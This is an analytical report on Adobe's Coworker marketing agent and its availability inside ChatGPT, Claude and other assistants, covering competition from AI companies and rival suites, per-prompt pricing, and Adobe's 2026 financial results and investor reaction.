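In its article introducing Coworker, Adobe argues that business software has always made its functions available only through a user interface: "If you couldn't click to it, you couldn't get to it." That made sense while people did all the work. An AI agent needs functions it can find and call directly, so Adobe wants to break its large applications into small capabilities that any agent can use. At the retailer, ChatGPT or the company's own inventory agent could then request a coat audience too, so building one would no longer require a person at a screen in Real-Time CDP.

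Adobe also told investors in March 2026 that it aims to meet customers wherever they work (Adobe, 2026). It had just put Acrobat and Express, its document and design applications, into ChatGPT, and it planned to integrate with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. According to 商傳媒, Adobe says that putting Coworker in a chat window people already use reduces the effort of switching between tools.

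On the same day, Matthew Swanson, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, pointed out that investors had seen several of Adobe's new partners as possible competitors, according to the transcript of Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Shantanu Narayen, then Adobe's chief executive, compared AI platforms to iOS, Android and web browsers. He said each new environment where people want to work is "additive to the opportunity".

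ChatGPT has more control over how people use Adobe's tools than an operating system ever has. On an iPhone, the user taps Adobe's icon and sees Adobe's screen, but in ChatGPT, OpenAI's model decides whether to call Adobe and then writes the answer itself.

Adobe may not have much choice. Anthropic has already tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser, and an agent like that could in principle click through Adobe's screens with a campaign manager's login. If Adobe offered no connection, some customers would probably try this. The agent would work more slowly and make more mistakes than one with a direct connection, and Adobe would have less control over how it used the software.

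Adobe is making the same choice in its creative business, where its Creative Agent was available in Claude and ChatGPT by June. On 10 November, Adobe (2026) previewed connections that will let outside agents use tools in Creative Cloud, the product family that includes Photoshop.

### Does an agent have to be where the work is?

*Coworker, Not Copilot* (2026), an article by the IT consultancy codecentric, makes a related argument about products from Databricks, Snowflake and Microsoft, though it doesn't mention Adobe. It argues that a lookup tool can stay in its own window because a person can read the answer and leave, whereas a tool that acts has to put its result somewhere, and the only useful place is the software where the work is done.

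The argument is weaker for Coworker than it first seems. When the campaign manager asks for a coat audience or a journey, the result belongs in Adobe's own applications. She makes the request in ChatGPT, but the work isn't done there. The argument fits better when the result leaves Adobe's software, for example if an analyst needs the coat figures in an Excel sheet.

codecentric also argues that other AI agents are a new type of user and, like people, need to reach a tool from wherever they are working. This half of its argument fits Adobe better. If the retailer has an agent that plans stock in Databricks, that agent can't easily use a tool made only for people, so Adobe has to offer it a connection or risk losing the job to a product that does.

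There is some evidence that buyers care about this. Futurum Group's *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker Aims to Disrupt Agentic AI in Customer Experience* draws on a survey of 830 people who make decisions about business software:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Better integration would make them more confident about spending more on business applications | 55% |
| Agent capabilities are a criterion when they buy business software | 52% |
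| Customer engagement is among the planned uses of AI agents | 44% |
| Data integration and application management is their top technology priority | 27% |
| AI agents are their top technology priority | 17% |

These answers support Adobe's connections at least as much as its agent, because more respondents put integrating their systems first than put agents first. The 52% figure is marked "n=446", so it may describe only part of the sample. The published results also don't show how many buyers want to run marketing software from ChatGPT, which is more specific than wanting agents or better integration.

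Futurum thinks Adobe's openness to other companies' systems gives customers more flexibility but creates more places where data can leak and makes consistent control harder. Futurum also works for technology companies, and it discloses that it used AI to help produce the article.

### What Adobe could lose

Unnamed industry observers quoted by 商傳媒 expect closed marketing suites to lose relative value as open standards let agents reach any system. That could hurt Adobe.

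If the campaign manager works in ChatGPT, she sees less of Adobe's software. She won't notice a new feature in Journey Optimizer, and she has less reason to learn how to use it. Software that people have spent years learning is hard to replace because they complain about losing it. As long as ChatGPT still finds her coat buyers, she may not complain about losing an application she hasn't opened in months.

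The assistant also has some influence over which company gets the work. If the retailer connects both Adobe and a competing email service to Claude, and the campaign manager asks for "a reminder to everyone who looked at a coat", Claude chooses between them. She can name Adobe in her request, but many people won't. There is no evidence that any of the assistants favours one supplier over another, though Adobe would find it hard to tell if one did.

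Charging per user also becomes harder to defend. Suppose twenty of the retailer's staff use an Adobe application only to look up coat sales, and each licence costs $1,000 a year (an invented price). They then start asking in ChatGPT instead, and the retailer cancels the licences, so Adobe loses $20,000 a year. If each person sends ten prompts a week for 44 weeks, Adobe gets 8,800 prompts. It would have to earn about $2.27 per prompt to make up the loss, or about 9 cents per credit at the current rate of 25 credits per prompt.

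Adobe has some protection because staff still need access to the application. But that access doesn't have to mean a full licence, and a customer whose staff never open the application has a good argument for a lower price.

Generative AI has already damaged one Adobe business. Adobe Stock sells ready-made pictures and video, and Adobe reported in March that it was shrinking faster than expected. Narayen put its size at about $450 million and said that without it, the company's recurring revenue would have grown by about 11.2% instead of 10.9%. Some customers no longer need to buy a stock picture of a winter coat because a model can generate one, but a model can't generate a retailer's list of the people who bought the coat.

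### Which parts could someone else replace?

In response to these risks, Adobe argues that the valuable part of its business is the software and data behind the chat window. Adobe (2026) describes Experience Platform as the "contextual layer" for agents, meaning that it supplies the data and business knowledge they need. The table rates each part of that claim. The ratings are judgements based on how the products work, since nobody has published a test.

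| What Adobe supplies | Could an AI company replace it? | Could a rival marketing suite replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the task | Yes, its model can already do this | Yes |
| Skills | Yes, they are mostly written instructions | Yes |
| Memory and business context | Partly | Partly |
| Joined customer profiles | Not without a customer database | Yes, after a long migration |
| Permissions and consent rules | Not for data that Adobe holds | Yes, but the retailer must set them up again |
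| Sending and timing messages | Not without a delivery system | Yes |

Coworker is the part of Adobe's offering most at risk of being replaced. Claude and ChatGPT can already plan the steps themselves when they connect directly to Adobe's applications. If their models keep improving, the retailer might decide it no longer needs a second model from Adobe. Adobe would then lose the charge for each Coworker prompt but keep the licences for Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer. This may be one reason Adobe recommends direct connections last.

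Skills offer little protection either, because a competent marketing team could write similar instructions for Claude. Other companies give their skills away. According to codecentric, Databricks and Microsoft have both published skills that teach outside agents to use their products.

Adobe faces more competition in supplying business context. Coworker gets this context from the retailer's Adobe software, but Databricks now has a feature, Ontology, that scans a company's data to map things like reporting lines and projects. Ontology could provide much of the same information as Coworker's memory, though not the reason last year's coat email failed.

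The retailer owns its customer data and can in principle take it elsewhere. It pays Adobe to join the records and use them quickly. In June, Adobe said that Experience Platform performs 35 trillion segment evaluations a day, each roughly a check of whether a customer fits an audience. In March, it reported that companies sent 216 million emails through its software during the 2026 Super Bowl. An AI company that wanted to replace this service would have to build a large delivery business that has little to do with language models.

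A rival marketing suite already has such a business, so Salesforce is a bigger threat than OpenAI to this part of Adobe's software. To switch, the retailer would have to move its profiles, rebuild its journeys and check every consent record, and it would be unlikely to start in the middle of the coat season. Agents could make the move cheaper, however, because they are good at copying and comparing hundreds of audience rules.

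Enforcing user permissions is necessary, since a company that couldn't do it would struggle to sell an agent to a bank, but it isn't unique to Adobe. According to codecentric, Databricks applies a user's normal access rights to requests from Excel or Claude, and Snowflake has a similar arrangement for Microsoft Teams.

Because Adobe charges for Coworker by use, its income from the product depends on how it measures use rather than on how many people have a licence. CXM reported that Adobe prices Coworker on outcomes, at a rate that rises with the value a customer sees, but the contract terms base the charge on the number of prompts. Under those terms, two retailers that each send ten prompts pay the same, even if one then sells $2 million worth of coats and the other sells none.

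In June, Adobe told investors that it was expanding its business models to charge for use and outcomes as well as subscriptions. It hasn't said how it would measure an outcome. For now, it seems willing to give up some Coworker income to get customers used to the agent. Constantin reported one example, a free offer for GenStudio customers.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gain

The companies that make the assistants want more paying business customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign*, writes that AI has become indispensable to programmers but is still experimental in other business functions, where the return is less clear. Marketing is one of those functions. ChatGPT can't do much for the retailer's campaign manager if it can't access her audiences, and Adobe's connection provides that access without OpenAI having to build any marketing software.

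Anthropic estimated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, produced more than $40 trillion of economic value worldwide in 2025. That is the value of the work, not what anyone would pay an AI company for help with it, but it shows why Anthropic wants Claude to be useful to more professions. Where customers pay for an assistant by use, each request to Coworker also adds a little to the revenue of the assistant's maker.

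OpenAI's second interest is advertising. Adobe is a partner in OpenAI's initiative to let brands create advertisements for ChatGPT, and a retailer whose marketers plan their coat campaign in ChatGPT may be more likely to advertise there.

Google gains in more ways than the others. Adobe's agent gives companies another reason to choose Gemini Enterprise, and Google sells the advertising space that many of Adobe's customers buy. Google's image model Nano Banana is also available in Adobe's creative software. Narayen described that arrangement as an exchange in which Adobe provides the customers and Google the technology. He also said the large platforms value Adobe's help with advertising because it gets campaigns running faster and shows which ones work.

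These interests explain why the AI companies welcome Adobe today, but they don't commit them to staying out of marketing. On 10 November, six days after Adobe's announcement, Anthropic released a spreadsheet application that competes with Excel and Google Sheets, even though it works with both Microsoft and Google in other areas.

### Hosts that sell their own agents

Databricks and Microsoft are the clearest examples of companies that host Coworker and compete for the same office workers. Databricks sells Genie One, which it calls an "agentic coworker". According to codecentric, Genie One launched on the same day that Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available.

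A week after Adobe's announcement, Databricks updated Genie again. The new version runs in the background all day, follows what an employee is doing and makes suggestions, Oreskovic reported. In January, Genie might detect 40,000 unsold coats in the retailer's warehouse and suggest a promotion before anyone in marketing has looked. An analyst could then have Coworker build the audience. Adobe would still get paid for that step, but Databricks would have started the campaign, and the retailer might come to see Genie as the agent that understands its business.

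If the retailer also keeps its customer records in Databricks, Genie could find the coat buyers itself, and Adobe would be needed only to send the messages. This is speculation, and Databricks has not announced such a plan.

Microsoft has less reason to worry, because many office workers already have Copilot. It keeps the user even if the retailer runs Coworker there, and it also keeps the work if the retailer chooses Microsoft's own agent. Futurum also counts Microsoft among Adobe's competitors in customer experience software.

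Other software companies have made choices similar to Adobe's in 2026:

| Company | Product | How it reaches users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Genie One | In Excel and Google Sheets, and through an MCP server in beta |
| Snowflake | CoWork, previously called Intelligence | In Microsoft Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Salesforce | Agentforce Coworker | Through Copilotforce, launched with Microsoft |
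| ZoomInfo | Data on companies and business contacts | Through a ChatGPT plugin |

So many firms have adopted the word "coworker" that it no longer distinguishes Adobe's product. Availability in other companies' software is becoming ordinary too.

In April, Walker (2026) argued in CX Today's *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker – What Does It Mean for the Future of Enterprise CX?* that Adobe was more open than Salesforce and Microsoft, whose agents were tied more closely to their own products. Copilotforce weakens that contrast. A retailer choosing between Adobe and Salesforce should probably compare how well each agent works inside the assistant its staff use, since both companies can now claim some presence there.

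Liz Miller, a Constellation Research analyst whom Walker also quotes, is more favourable. She credits Adobe with years of unglamorous work on its data systems and on AI models that businesses can trust, and thinks Coworker could be the reward. Her view fits the earlier comparison, in which the data systems were harder to replace than the agent. Walker questions whether large companies will trust Adobe to coordinate work across systems they don't want it to own.

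### What Adobe's results show

Adobe's latest published results cover the quarter that ended on 28 August 2026, so they include Coworker's first eleven weeks on sale but not the November integrations. The main figures come from Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) and Nordqvist's *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands* (2026).

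| Measure | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $6.76 billion | +13% |
| Subscriptions: creative and marketing professionals | $4.65 billion | +13% |
| Subscriptions: business professionals and consumers | $1.91 billion | +16% |
| Annualised recurring revenue from "AI-first" products | More than $650 million | More than +150% |

None of these lines shows what Adobe earns from marketing software. The creative and marketing group includes both a freelance designer's Photoshop subscription and a bank's Experience Platform contract. The business professionals group consists largely of Acrobat and Express users.

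Annualised recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given moment, which, as Nordqvist points out, is not the same as revenue. Adobe's total ARR was $27.5 billion, so the AI-first products made up about 2.4% of it. Their share of growth was larger. Between June and September, Adobe's reported total rose by about $400 million, and the AI-first part rose by roughly $150 million. The $150 million is approximate because both AI-first figures behind it are minimums ("more than"), and some of it may come from customers who switched from an older Adobe product.

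The figures for the customer experience business are more encouraging but less complete. In June, Adobe said that the business's AI-first annual recurring revenue (ARR) had quadrupled in a year, but it gave no dollar amount, so the size of the increase is unclear. CXM's headline described the increase as revenue, but Adobe was referring to ARR. Subscription revenue from Experience Platform and the applications built on it grew by more than 30%.

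Adobe also reported that over 80% of the companies using Experience Platform or Experience Manager now use the agents built into those products. In March it had reported 70% for Experience Platform's AI Assistant alone. Adobe probably counts a company the same way whether one employee asks one question a month or the whole department uses an agent daily, so these percentages are little help in estimating how much Adobe could earn by charging per prompt.

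Coworker sales can't have affected the June figures, because the product went on sale after that quarter ended. Since then, Adobe hasn't published separate revenue for Coworker or said how many prompts come from outside assistants.

The strategy is unlikely to change soon. Anil Chakravarthy, who had run the customer experience business, succeeded Narayen as chief executive on 1 December, a change Adobe (2026) announced in September. On that month's earnings call, he named "open ecosystem connectivity" among Adobe's advantages, along with its knowledge of customer experience and its controls over what agents do.

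### How investors have reacted

Investors' main doubt is whether Adobe can make money from the use of AI. *Adobe postQ*, an S&P Global report on the June results (Garg, 2026), found that this doubt remained even though Adobe had beaten analysts' average forecasts for revenue, earnings and ARR.

Lower expected growth in Adobe's existing business helps explain this. In June, Adobe kept its 2026 financial year target for growth in annual recurring revenue (ARR) at 10.2%, but the target now included Semrush, a newly acquired company with about $480 million of ARR. Adobe started the year with $25.66 billion of ARR, so Semrush adds about 1.9 percentage points. Without it, the target fell to about 8.3%.

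Adobe gave two reasons for the change. It was steering more people to free versions of Acrobat and Firefly, its AI tool for making images and video, and it had postponed planned changes to its Creative Cloud range. Neither reason has much to do with Coworker, but the free versions and the integrations with ChatGPT and Claude both make Adobe's software easier to reach first, and Adobe expects to make money from them later.

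Adobe's shares fell by more than 2% after the results in September. 钛媒体's *Adobe第三财季营收、利润双双超预期，AI产品ARR增150%，Q4指引略逊于预期* (2026) attributed the fall to the forecast for the next quarter, whose midpoint of $6.825 billion was slightly below the $6.85 billion analysts expected. Holloway (2026), in *Adobe posts record Q3 revenue, but CEO exit clouds outlook*, also mentions the change of chief executive and reports that the shares later recovered part of the loss.

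No published report seems to link a change in Adobe's share price to the 4 November announcement. In late November, *Adobe-Aktie im KI-Stresstest* (2026) summarised an opinion from the investment site Seeking Alpha that AI threatens Adobe's main sources of income but that the shares may be cheap enough to buy. This is one view of the whole company, and Photoshop probably matters more to it than Coworker does.

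Adobe's next results are due on 9 December, according to OpenCapital's *Adobe ADBE Q2 2026 earnings* (2026). They will cover only the first few weeks of the November integrations, so if Adobe reports how much Coworker is used in outside assistants, that figure would be more informative than total revenue.
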